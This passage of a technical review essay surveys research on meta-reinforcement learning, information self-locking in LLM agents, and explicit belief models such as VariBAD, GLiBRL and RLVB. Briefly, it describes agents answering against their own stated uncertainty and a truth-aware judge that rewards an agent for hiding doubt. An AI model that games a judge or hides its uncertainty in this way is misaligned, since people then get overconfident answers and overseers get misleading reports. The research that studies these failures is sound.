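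The third explanation also leaves the designer with the problem of foreseeing ambiguities in the reward. A designer who thought to train CoinRun agents on levels where reaching the end is rewarded and collecting the coin is not would already have noticed the ambiguity, and could remove it by moving the coin in a small share of levels. Meta-RL helps with an unnoticed ambiguity only if the agent has learned a way to find out what is rewarded, and that way also works there. The agents in the photograph task managed this with new photographs, but the problem had the same structure in every episode, with one of two pictures rewarded throughout.

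## Fourth explanation: rewarding outcomes does not teach information gathering

Even when tasks vary and an agent has to find out what is wanted in each one, training may fail to teach it to ask. Suppose an assistant has to recommend one of two laptops to a user whose preferences it does not know, and can ask about them first. If it asks but ignores the reply, it succeeds no more often than by guessing, so a reward for the final recommendation does not reinforce asking. Meta-RL agents have the same problem getting exploration started.

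The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from language-model agents, which act by writing text. At each turn the model writes reasoning and then a question, a command or a final answer. At the next turn it reads the environment's response, usually along with the text of all earlier turns, so it has a record of everything that has happened. Developers train the model to predict text and then often train it further by RL with an outcome reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

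### One reward for many turns

GRPO is a common algorithm for this second stage. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including any turns that contributed nothing. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

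In the laptop example, suppose that a guess is right half the time and that an agent uses the reply with probability u after asking. An agent that asks then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5u. If u is 1, asking raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, which a few episodes are enough to show. If u is 0.05, asking raises it by only 2.5 points, and it takes about 800 episodes with the question and 800 without before the difference is as large as its standard error. The gain from learning to use the reply is also small when the agent rarely asks. If it asks in 5 per cent of episodes, using every reply correctly raises its overall success rate by at most 2.5 points.

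### Information self-locking

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in training and named it information self-locking. They distinguish action selection, which determines what evidence the agent gets, from belief tracking, which determines how it interprets that evidence.

In one of their tasks, Preference Estimation, a simulated user has hidden weights on the attributes of some items. At each turn the agent picks two items and a few attributes, learns which item the user prefers on those attributes, and revises its estimate of the weights. A comparison is informative only if each item is better on at least one of the chosen attributes. If one laptop is faster and lighter, the user will prefer it regardless of how much they value each attribute. In another task, MediQ, the agent questions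 a simulated patient so that it can choose among possible answers to a medical question.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO and an outcome reward. In both tasks the reward rose during training, but the agent's questions became no more informative, and sometimes less. Its belief tracking improved only a little.

To see why, the researchers kept the agent's questions fixed but had a better method process the answers, such as a hand-written update rule or a stronger model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. The questions had been worth asking, but the agent used the answers so poorly that the reward used in training didn't reflect their value.

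They also replaced every reply from the MediQ patient with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.25 to 30.50 per cent before RL, and from 61.00 to 55.50 per cent after it. Training therefore raised accuracy by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and by about 20 points when the patient answered normally. The agent had become better at the task but not at learning from the patient, and it stuck to its first judgment more often than before.

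Zou and colleagues also give a mathematical account. Let I measure how much the agent's questions would raise the probability of the truth if an ideal Bayesian processed the answers, and let C measure how much the agent's own updates raise it. When both are low, a training step of size η can improve them by at most

ΔI ≤ η α C

ΔC ≤ η (β₁ I + β₂ C)

apart from very small terms, where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. The first line does not contain I, so the questions can improve only as fast as the agent's use of the answers allows. The result rests on several technical assumptions, and it proves a delay rather than a permanent trap, since these bounds still allow both quantities to grow exponentially from a low start.

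### Moving credit within an episode

The proposed remedy, AREW, keeps the outcome reward but changes how training distributes credit among the turns. It labels a question as good if the reply contained new evidence and bad if it did not. It can also label a belief update as good if the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rose. If an episode has four good questions and two bad ones, AREW adds λ/4 to the advantage of each good one and subtracts λ/2 from each bad one, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The changes add up to zero, so they only move credit between turns.

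The table shows the average outcome reward on test problems, multiplied by 100, for Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO. In FloDial, the agent asks questions to find the cause of a technical fault.

| Task | PPO alone | AREW for questions | AREW for questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per comparison | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per comparison | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
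| MediQ | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

AREW beat the ordinary algorithm in 27 of 28 comparisons across two models. Labelling only the questions also improved belief tracking, which is consistent with better evidence giving the agent more to learn from.

The exact sizes of these gains are less certain. When the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random in the three-attribute task, the score fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but with 20 per cent flipped it was 65.0. With half flipped, which leaves no information in the labels, it was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary PPO. Results seem to vary a lot between runs, so a gain of ten points in a single task is weak evidence by itself, and the consistency of the gains across tasks is more convincing.

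AREW also helped in a customer-service test where the agent had to fix telephone problems by using its own tools or by guiding a simulated user. Under ordinary PPO, the agent came to rely on the user to make the repairs, so it did poorly on problems that required its own tools. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with PPO and 0.50 with AREW.

### When outcome reward is enough

Outcome reward works much better if the model already tracks a belief before RL begins. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they knew exactly what a model had seen and what it should do. In one of the puzzles, a key opens a locked chest 80 per cent of the time. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed key looks the same in both cases.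 If 5 per cent of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures, is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. On the agent's last attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.44. The agent should therefore try the key twice and then switch.

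Small language models were trained from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted Bayesian player. The player used posterior sampling, switching to the hammer with probability π(k). The models learned this strategy almost perfectly, choosing the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two.

GRPO then moved these probabilities towards the better choice. It lowered the probability of choosing the hammer to 10 per cent after one failure, when the key is still better, and raised it to 77 per cent after two. On new problems, RL closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. The paper describes the trained agents as "decisive, not stubborn", since training did not simply make them favour the key, as one might have expected because the key earns most of the rewards. Their action probabilities no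 longer matched the Bayesian belief, because the reward depends only on making the right choice.

RL did not teach the models to switch early when the researchers made early switching very rare in the games the models learned from. When it appeared in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups still learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and RL made switching even rarer. Runs usually learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none.

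The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win predicted whether a run succeeded. The researchers calculated this number from the original model, before any RL. A run had a one in ten chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine in ten chance with about 80.

This count explains why large groups can be wasteful. If 5 per cent of locks have changed and 1 per cent of attempts on a changed lock switch and win, a budget of 102,400 attempts gives about 51 winning switches whatever the group size. With groups of 4, they fall in about 50 different groups. With groups of 256, only 20 groups have a changed lock, and about 18 of those contain a winning switch. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

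The count also shows that an agent may fail to learn only because it had too little training. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted. Some self-locked agents might likewise escape with more training. However, the threshold of 35 applies only to this world and training recipe. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers could not run the RL test on a 7-billion-parameter model because it did not play whole games reliably.

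The puzzle also leaves out the hardest part of information gathering, which is taking an action whose only benefit is the information. Every use of the key is an attempt to open the chest, so the agent learns from failures without taking any extra actions. The experiment is good evidence that outcome reward can teach an agent to act on information, but it provides little evidence about whether outcome reward can teach an agent to look for it.

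### Beliefs that agents do not act on

Some agents have the relevant information and still choose badly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits described in words, such as a room with coloured buttons that give different rewards. With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. They mostly settled on the best button they had found in the first ten presses. When they did not write out their reasoning first, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

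The models reasoned correctly in 87 per cent of cases, but in 64 per cent of those cases, according to the paper's introduction, they still took the greedy action, the best one found so far. The paper calls this the knowing-doing gap.

RL on the bandits narrowed the gap and increased exploration, though exploration stayed below the best level. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' results because the training signal here was much richer. The agent saw a reward after every press, and each press was also credited with later rewards, so an early test of a new button could get credit for the better presses that followed.

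Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap inside a model. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9-by-9 grid written out as text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. They also used inverse RL, which infers from an agent's choices how much it appears to value each outcome. They then calculated

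gap = value of the best action under the decoded belief − value of the action taken

where both values are averages over the states the belief allows. A gap of zero means that the action fits the belief, even if the belief is wrong.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. But the decoded beliefs became less precise, so the improvement did not come from more precise beliefs about the grid. The probe identified the exact position in 34.8 per cent of held-out cases before the reasoning and in 13.1 per cent after it.

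These figures depend on estimates of the model's values, and the estimates were poor. The model had four possible actions, and the estimated values predicted 29.2 per cent of its held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Estimation error may account for part of the apparent gap, and the better fit after reasoning may account for part of its fall. The clearest evidence comes from three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. The actions followed the written reasoning more closely than the decoded information. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-choice action usually changed the choice, while targeted edits to the model's internal state seldom produced the intended action.

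Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, tested agents that did lack information. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it should lift another cup before answering. The researchers tested three vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Before each action, the model had to write a line listing the answers that were still possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the line named several answers, the models gave a final answer 3 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

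### Training a separate belief

If an agent does not use the information it has, a designer can make its actions depend on an explicit belief. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two language models. The first takes the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes an updated belief as a list of claims. Each claim has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". The second model chooses an action based on the goal, this list and the latest observation, without access to the earlier history.

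Both models are trained with PPO. The action model gets an outcome reward. The belief model gets a reward that combines eventual success with scores for consistent updates, correct claims and varied use of the labels. Another language model scores consistency and correctness. Before RL, the belief model learns the format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini.

The researchers trained the agents on one kind of text adventure and tested them on that kind and two others. The table shows average success rates in per cent for two base models.

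| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no separate belief | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for task success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model frozen during RL | 51.3 | 56.7 |

With the belief model frozen, the agent did worse than one with no separate belief, probably because it saw a poor summary of the history instead of the history itself. Rewarding the belief model only for task success lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5 points and the larger one's by 18.5. Outcome reward was therefore nearly enough for the smaller model, although both models had already benefited from examples from GPT-5.4 mini.

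The beliefs were only moderately accurate. The researchers measured them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), which improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. The paper describes 0.28 as below the chance level of 0.25, but it is above it. Stating 50 per cent for every claim would have scored better, so Agent-BRACE's advantage did not come from well-calibrated probabilities. Part of the error may come from the scoring, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero.

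A judge that knows the truth can also reward an agent for hiding its doubt. Suppose the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4 and the judge scores a belief by the share of its claims that are true. "Cup 2 or cup 4" scores 0.5. Naming one cup scores 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5 if the cups are equally likely. But if one cup has a 60 per cent chance, naming it alone averages 0.6, which is higher than the score for naming both. Sin and colleagues raise this objection against Agent-BRACE and propose scoring agents against the evidence instead.

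### Rewarding actions that fit the evidence

In their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), the training simulator uses the rules of the task to calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen so far. A teacher program looks ahead from these probabilities and compares answering now with gathering more evidence. The agent's reward at each turn is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. With two cups left, lifting either gets a reward of about 0, and answering gets −7.42 even if the answer is right.

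The algorithm samples several possible turns from the same point in an episode and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely, so it doesn't have to share one reward among many turns. Despite the method's name, the main version never scores the belief the agent writes down.

Sin and colleagues trained agents on a set of games called HiddenGames and also tested them on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small movable window. In RoboQuest, it controls a simulated robot in a kitchen. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B.

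| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| None, but the agent writes its belief | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 24.9 | 15.2 | 24.3 |
| PPO with outcome reward and judged beliefs | 25.9 | 15.1 | 38.7 |
| RLVB | 36.2 | 28.7 | 61.2 |
| RLVB that scores only the written belief | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Averaged over three models and the three benchmarks, RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points, and GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it by 1.0. When the evidence was insufficient and the trained agents had listed several answers in their own line, they answered on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of turns.

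Rewarding the written belief alone did not help (last row of the table), though that run used fewer training samples. Adding this reward to the main one did not help either. An agent can learn to write a better belief and still fail to notice when the belief is wrong. In HiddenGames, the Qwen3-VL-4B agent trained with both rewards answered almost every time its written belief named one answer, though on about half of those turns the evidence still allowed several.

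RLVB mainly taught the agents when to stop. They did better because they gathered more evidence before answering. Their steps were no more informative than those of the untrained models, and their answers were no more accurate given the same amount of evidence. They did not improve in games where a typical step reveals almost nothing, such as Minesweeper.

Outcome reward should also have favoured lifting another cup. An agent that answers with two cups left is right half the time, while one more lift reveals the answer for a small time penalty. The incentive was therefore right on average, but the agents got too little signal to learn it. By the end of GRPO training, between 19 and 53 per cent of groups contained no success, so the model learned nothing from them. Every method had at most 50 updates, so the comparison shows that agents learn faster with evidence-based rewards, but not that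 outcome reward would never work.

### Hidden rewards and other hidden facts

Most of these experiments are about uncertainty over the state of the world.

| Task | What the agent does not know | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with buttons | How much each button pays | Reward |
| Mathematics with BARL | Which answer earns the reward | Reward |
| Preference Estimation | How much the user values each attribute | Similar to reward |
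| MediQ and FloDial | The diagnosis or fault | World |
| Locked chest | Whether the lock has changed | World |
| Cups and similar games | Where or what the hidden object is | World |
| Text adventures | Unseen rooms and objects | World |
| Grid with key and door | Nothing, since the whole grid is visible | World |

Preference Estimation is a borderline case. The hidden weights are in effect the user's reward function, but the agent's own reward is for estimating them correctly. Its instructions explain this, so it is never uncertain about its own objective.

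BARL, Zhang and colleagues' method for reasoning models, deals with reward more directly because it treats candidate answers as reward hypotheses. Each hypothesis's initial weight is the model's probability for that answer. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of r′ for a step and the actual reward is r, BARL multiplies the hypothesis's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−β|r − r′|), where β sets how heavily errors are penalized. It then values each reasoning step by the weighted average of the step's value under each hypothesis. During training, a step earns reward according to how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer, so the model does not depend on a single reward at the end.

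In a small test, a model earned a reward only for repeating a symbol from the prompt exactly three times, and the test prompts used different symbols from the training prompts. The model trained with ordinary RL memorized the training solutions and failed on the new symbols. The model trained with BARL learned to try strategies and drop the ones that did not work. On mathematics problems, the number of times a model reconsidered its approach was not strongly related to its accuracy, so this number is a poor measure of whether the model is using a belief.

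Assigning credit to a question should be equally hard whether the answer is about reward or the world. But in all of these tasks the agent knows what kind of information it needs, such as a diagnosis, a location or a set of preferences. None of them requires it to work out the goal from scratch, as the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark do.

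## Whether an agent needs an explicit belief

Once the training tasks vary, a designer can train a network with memory on return alone and let it form whatever belief the tasks require, as in RL². The designer can instead give the agent a separate belief component with its own training signal. Agent-BRACE does this and represents beliefs in words, but most deep RL methods of this kind use numbers.

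The main argument for building in a belief is that training on return improves inference only indirectly, while a component trained to predict rewards gets feedback at every step, however the policy uses its predictions. The main argument against is that the designer has to choose a form for the belief, and a poor choice can lose information that a plain memory would have kept. Mikulik and colleagues' networks had no built-in belief and still matched exact Bayesian agents, though only on very simple tasks.

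### How VariBAD infers the task

*VariBAD*, by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues, represents whatever differs between tasks as a short list of numbers, m. Training, rather than the designer, determines what the numbers mean, and it involves three networks.

1. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in m. Together these define a Gaussian distribution q_t(m), which is the agent's belief after t steps.
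2. The decoder takes a value of m drawn from that distribution and predicts the rewards and next states of the whole interaction with the task, including steps that the encoder has not yet seen.
3. The policy takes the current state and the means and variances, and chooses an action.

The decoder has to predict future steps because otherwise the encoder could do well by storing a record of the past. The decoder can predict the reward in a place the agent has not visited only if m contains what the history implies about that place.

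The objective for the encoder and decoder after t steps is

ELBO_t = E[ log p(whole interaction | m) ] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term is high when the decoder gives a high probability to what actually happened, given the agent's actions. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief is from the previous one, so the encoder pays a price for changing its belief and should do so only when the change improves the predictions. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because the expression is never larger than the log probability that the model gives to the interaction. The full objective adds the return:

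E[ return + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ]

where the average is over training tasks and λ sets the weight of the predictions.

In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy on return and the encoder, which produces the belief, only on prediction. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this separation because return is a noisy training signal and would push the encoder towards whatever helps the current policy, which keeps changing. Their method, CRAFT, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and also hides the agent's actions from the encoder. They report faster adaptation on simulated robot-arm tasks, where the states show how the arm moved. The same design would fail on a bandit, because without the actions the encoder can't tell which choice produced each payoff.

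After training, VariBAD doesn't use its decoder or update its weights. Without the decoder and its objective, the method reduces to RL². Comparing the two therefore nearly tests whether a built-in belief helps, though VariBAD also differs from RL² because it summarizes the history as a distribution.

### Searching for a hidden goal

The clearest demonstration uses a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to find a goal that could be in any cell except those around the start. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. It returns to the start after each 15-step episode, and the goal moves after four episodes. The layout never changes, so the agent is uncertain only about reward.

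If 20 cells could still contain the goal, the decoder's best prediction is a 5 per cent chance of reward in each. After the agent finds ten of them empty, this rises to 10 per cent for each of the other ten. The decoder learned this pattern. It predicted no chance of reward in cells the agent had visited, and the agent searched the rest until it found the goal. The variances then fell close to zero.

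Fifteen steps are too few to check every cell, so the Bayes-optimal strategy is to search in the first episode in a way that leaves the unchecked cells on a single shortest path from the start. In the second episode, the agent can walk along that path and reach the goal as quickly as if it had known the goal's location. VariBAD nearly achieved this, and from the third episode on it matched an agent that knows the goal.

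RL² also came very close to the Bayes-optimal return. Out of 20 training runs each, VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal strategy in four and RL² in none. In the other runs of both methods, the cells the agent left unchecked did not all lie on one shortest path. If the two methods were equally likely to find the exact strategy, all four successes would come from VariBAD about 5 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

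The agents differed more clearly when they ran for two more episodes than in training. RL² got worse after the fourth episode, and VariBAD did not. The researchers suspect that RL²'s 128-number memory drifts, whereas VariBAD's belief remains stable once the goal is known.

They also tested both methods on simulated robots, some of which had to work out from the reward which way to run or how fast. Both methods adapted within a single episode. RL² did worse when a two-legged runner had to choose between running forwards and backwards, and its training was slower and less stable. When the runner had to find a target speed, RL² sometimes lost performance between episodes, but the researchers say this may be due to implementation details, since another group did not see the same drop.

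VariBAD would not help in CoinRun if the coin were always at the end of the level in training, because the decoder could predict every reward without using m. Zintgraf and colleagues write that on a task unlike those in training, the encoder may update its belief wrongly, and the policy may respond poorly to a belief it wasn't trained on.

### What PEARL does differently

PEARL (Rakelly et al., 2019) also learns a distribution over a hidden task variable, but uses it for posterior sampling, so its policy receives only one sampled value of the variable at a time. VariBAD's policy receives the uncertainty as an input and can learn to behave differently when the variance is high.

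In the grid, posterior sampling means picking a possible goal cell, walking straight to it, and picking another if the goal is not there. The agent crosses cells it has already checked, and even with a perfect belief it needs six episodes to match an agent that knows the goal, while the Bayes-optimal agent needs two. PEARL showed the same weakness on the runner. In the first two episodes it sometimes ran the wrong way because it had sampled the wrong direction. Across the robot tasks, it began to do well only from the third episode.

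PEARL treats each step of experience as a separate piece of evidence whose order does not matter, so it can learn from old experience. It needed far fewer training steps than VariBAD and ran for roughly 24 hours, compared with 48 for VariBAD.

However, You and Kurniawati point out a flaw in how PEARL combines evidence. It multiplies together one Gaussian for each observation. Certainty can be measured by precision, the inverse of the variance. If the prior has precision 1 and each observation adds 1, the correct precision after ten observations is 11. But if each Gaussian is the correct belief after a single observation, it has precision 2, and the product of ten has precision 20 because it counts the prior ten times. To produce the correct total, the network would have to output precision 2 when there is one observation and 1.1 when there are ten. It can't make this adjustment because it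 processes each observation separately, without the number of observations as an input.

### Posterior collapse and exact updates

VariBAD's belief can also fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution whatever the agent has observed. This keeps the Kullback–Leibler term close to zero. Early in training, the decoder has not yet learned to use m, so changing the belief increases that term without improving the decoder's predictions. Training can get stuck in this state, with a decoder that predicts the average over all tasks. A less drastic problem is the amortization gap, which arises because one encoder has to produce a belief for every possible history in a single pass. For most histories, some other Gaussian would fit better than the one it outputs.

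You and Kurniawati avoid both problems with a method called GLiBRL. A neural network turns each step of experience into a list of features, and the model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features plus Gaussian noise. The features are the same for all tasks, and only the weights differ. Under these assumptions Bayes' rule has an exact solution. If C holds the features of the steps so far, r the rewards, w the prior mean of the weights and Ξ their prior precision, the new mean is

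w′ = (CᵀC + Ξ)⁻¹ (Cᵀr + Ξw)

GLiBRL models transitions in the same way and also estimates the amount of noise. The order of the observations does not affect its estimates, as Bayes' rule implies for a fixed task. Because GLiBRL can compute the probability of the data exactly, it trains the features on that probability directly instead of on a lower bound.

The update is exact only for the assumed model. If no combination of the learned features can express a new task's reward, GLiBRL will fit the best combination it has and treat the rest as noise. More data will then narrow its belief around the wrong weights.

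GLiBRL's policy also receives only the means. You and Kurniawati tried giving it the covariances, which express the uncertainty, but training became unstable. They also rescale the means to a length of nearly 1, which removes more information about the uncertainty. In a model with a single weight, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with variance 1, one reward of 1 gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A hundred rewards that average 1 give a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Rescaling turns both means into about 1, so the policy receives nearly the same input after one reward as after a hundred. With many features, the direction of the vector of means may still contain some trace of the amount of data. Even so, GLiBRL has an exact belief but gives its policy less information about uncertainty than VariBAD does.

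This form of the belief worked best in their experiments, and rescaling accounted for most of the gain. Agents given the unscaled means did poorly, even though the underlying belief was the same. An exact belief is therefore not enough if the policy receives it in a form that is hard to learn from.

On the robot runners, GLiBRL matched or beat VariBAD, RL² and a transformer method, TrMRL, with a tenth of their training steps. This is weak evidence on whether the explicit belief helped, because GLiBRL used SAC, an RL algorithm that reuses old experience, while the other three used PPO, which does not. GLiBRL also beat PEARL, which used SAC too, by a factor of up to 1.8. But the researchers measured returns before any separate adaptation period, which puts PEARL at a disadvantage.

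The comparison on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, is more informative. Agents trained on 10 tasks (ML10) or 45 tasks (ML45) and were then tested on five new ones. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate in both settings. The table shows each method's average rank across the five new tasks during training, where lower is better. MAML learns starting weights that a few steps of further training can adapt to a new task.

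| Method | How it adapts | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | Built-in belief | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | Further training | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| ECET | Memory | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | Memory | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | Memory | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | Memory | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | Built-in belief | 3.94 | 3.83 |

The two methods with a built-in belief rank near opposite ends of the table, and RL² ranks above VariBAD in both columns. The quality of the belief and its implementation seem to matter more than whether there is one. Some of the ranks also mean little. On ML45's bin-picking task, six of the seven methods have exactly the same average rank, as they would if all six always failed. The comparison is also uneven, because You and Kurniawati wrote their own version of VariBAD for these tasks, reran RL² and MAML with somebody else's improved code, and took the scores of the other three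 from an earlier paper.

It is also uncertain how much posterior collapse contributed to VariBAD's low rank. You and Kurniawati's plots show that GLiBRL's internal representation separates tasks with different target speeds much better than TrMRL's does. But TrMRL has no distribution that could collapse, so the plots do not test whether collapse explains VariBAD's rank.

### Planning with a learned belief

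In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent works out how each possible result would change its belief. VariBAD doesn't do this when it acts, so its policy has to learn by trial and error which actions are worth taking at each belief. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner that looks ahead using sequential Monte Carlo, which explores many simulated futures in parallel.

The planner starts with K copies of the current state and belief. In each copy, the policy proposes an action, the learned model predicts a reward and a next state, and the encoder updates the belief as if the result were real. The planner then weights the copies by their rewards and an estimate of later rewards, duplicates promising copies, and drops poor ones. It repeats this process for a few steps. The agent acts on the outcome, and the policy network learns to imitate it. According to de Vries and colleagues,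 earlier attempts to add planning to VariBAD kept the belief fixed during the simulation. Such a planner can't account for the benefit of an action whose only effect is to provide information.

They tested the method on a small grid with uncertain rewards and on a task where the agent searches for the best value of an unknown function. In the grid, raising the budget from 8 copies and one step of lookahead to 32 copies and four steps clearly improved the agent. Both rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the function task, the lookahead was always one step, and going from 8 copies to 32 made the agent slightly worse. The researchers suggest that having fewer copies adds noise, which keeps the agent exploring. In both tasks, performance levelled off early and then declined a little.

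These results support planning over beliefs where actions have later consequences, but they don't show that VariBASeD beats an agent with plain memory. The only baseline was RL², which learned nothing in either task. The researchers acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason. This seems likely, since RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal return in VariBAD's grid task. They did not compare VariBASeD with VariBAD.

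### Finding rewards during meta-training

A built-in belief doesn't solve the problem of getting exploration started, because the decoder learns only from what the agent encounters. If the agent finds the goal in one of every thousand training episodes, a decoder that predicts no reward anywhere is almost always right, and the resulting belief is no help in choosing where to look.

Two methods from 2021 address this. HyperX extends VariBAD with two bonuses during meta-training, one for reaching new combinations of state and belief and one for reaching situations that the decoder predicts badly. Because the first bonus depends on the belief, the agent can earn it by returning to a familiar corridor after reading a sign that changes its belief, which an ordinary novelty bonus would not reward.

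DREAM separates learning to find information from learning to use it. Each training task comes with a label. One policy learns to perform the task from a compressed version of the label that keeps only what the policy needs. A second policy earns reward for collecting experience from which a network can recover that compressed version. In Wang and colleagues' bandit with eleven arms, the first policy would learn to pull the arm that the label indicates, and the second would learn to pull the eleventh arm, whose payoff identifies the best one. The agent no longer has to learn both steps at once, but the designer has to supply the labels. DREAM also ignores the reward that the agent gives up while exploring, which a Bayes-optimal agent would weigh against the value of the information.

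### The case for plain memory

In principle, an ordinary RL algorithm with a recurrent network can handle any task with hidden information, including meta-RL, but earlier papers had found that it did worse than methods designed for a particular type of problem. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argue in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that these specialized methods had mostly beaten poorly built recurrent agents. They chose the network's design and training settings more carefully and tested the result on 21 environments from six of those papers. In 18 of the 21, it learned faster and reached better final performance than the specialized methods.

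This is strong evidence about return because the environments came from papers that introduced the specialized methods, which should, if anything, have favoured those methods. The result also casts doubt on any comparison in which the recurrent agent does badly and nobody has tried to improve it, such as the one with VariBASeD.

The result does not show that the recurrent agents had formed a belief. The 21 environments cover several kinds of hidden information and may not all involve uncertainty about reward. An agent could also score well by following a fixed rule that uses no probabilities.

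Newer work therefore examines the agent's internal state as well as its return. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds modules that predict future observations to a meta-RL agent, compares the agent's internal representation with the exact Bayesian belief, and concludes that prediction brings the two closer. According to its introduction, earlier studies had used prediction to improve performance without establishing how it changes the representation or why that helps. The result supports VariBAD's training signal more than its particular form of belief, since an agent with plain memory can also learn to predict.

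### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would give every agent the same RL algorithm, number of training steps and tuning effort. It would also count the computation each agent uses when acting, since a planner like VariBASeD's runs dozens of simulations for each decision. And it should include an agent with plain memory that learns to predict rewards but has no separate belief. If that agent did as well as VariBAD, the benefit would come from prediction, but if it did worse, some of the benefit would come from VariBAD's built-in distribution.

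The tasks should be small enough for researchers to calculate the exact belief but large enough that an agent needs to track more than a few counts. The hidden goal in a grid is a good candidate. Researchers should also compare the agents' beliefs on the same histories. Otherwise a better agent can look worse, as happened when You and Kurniawati compared two versions of GLiBRL. On both ML10 and ML45, the version that succeeded more often made larger prediction errors, probably because it reached more varied situations and larger rewards, which are harder to predict.

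Some of the tests should fall outside the training distribution. For example, researchers could put the goal next to the start, where it never was in training. When the agent steps on the goal and receives a reward of 1, every hypothesis it learned gives that result zero probability, so Bayes' rule leaves its updated belief undefined. An agent that has learned to stay wherever it receives 1 would do well, but one whose policy depends on its belief might walk away to search the cells that the belief still allows. Nobody can predict which kind of agent each training method would produce.

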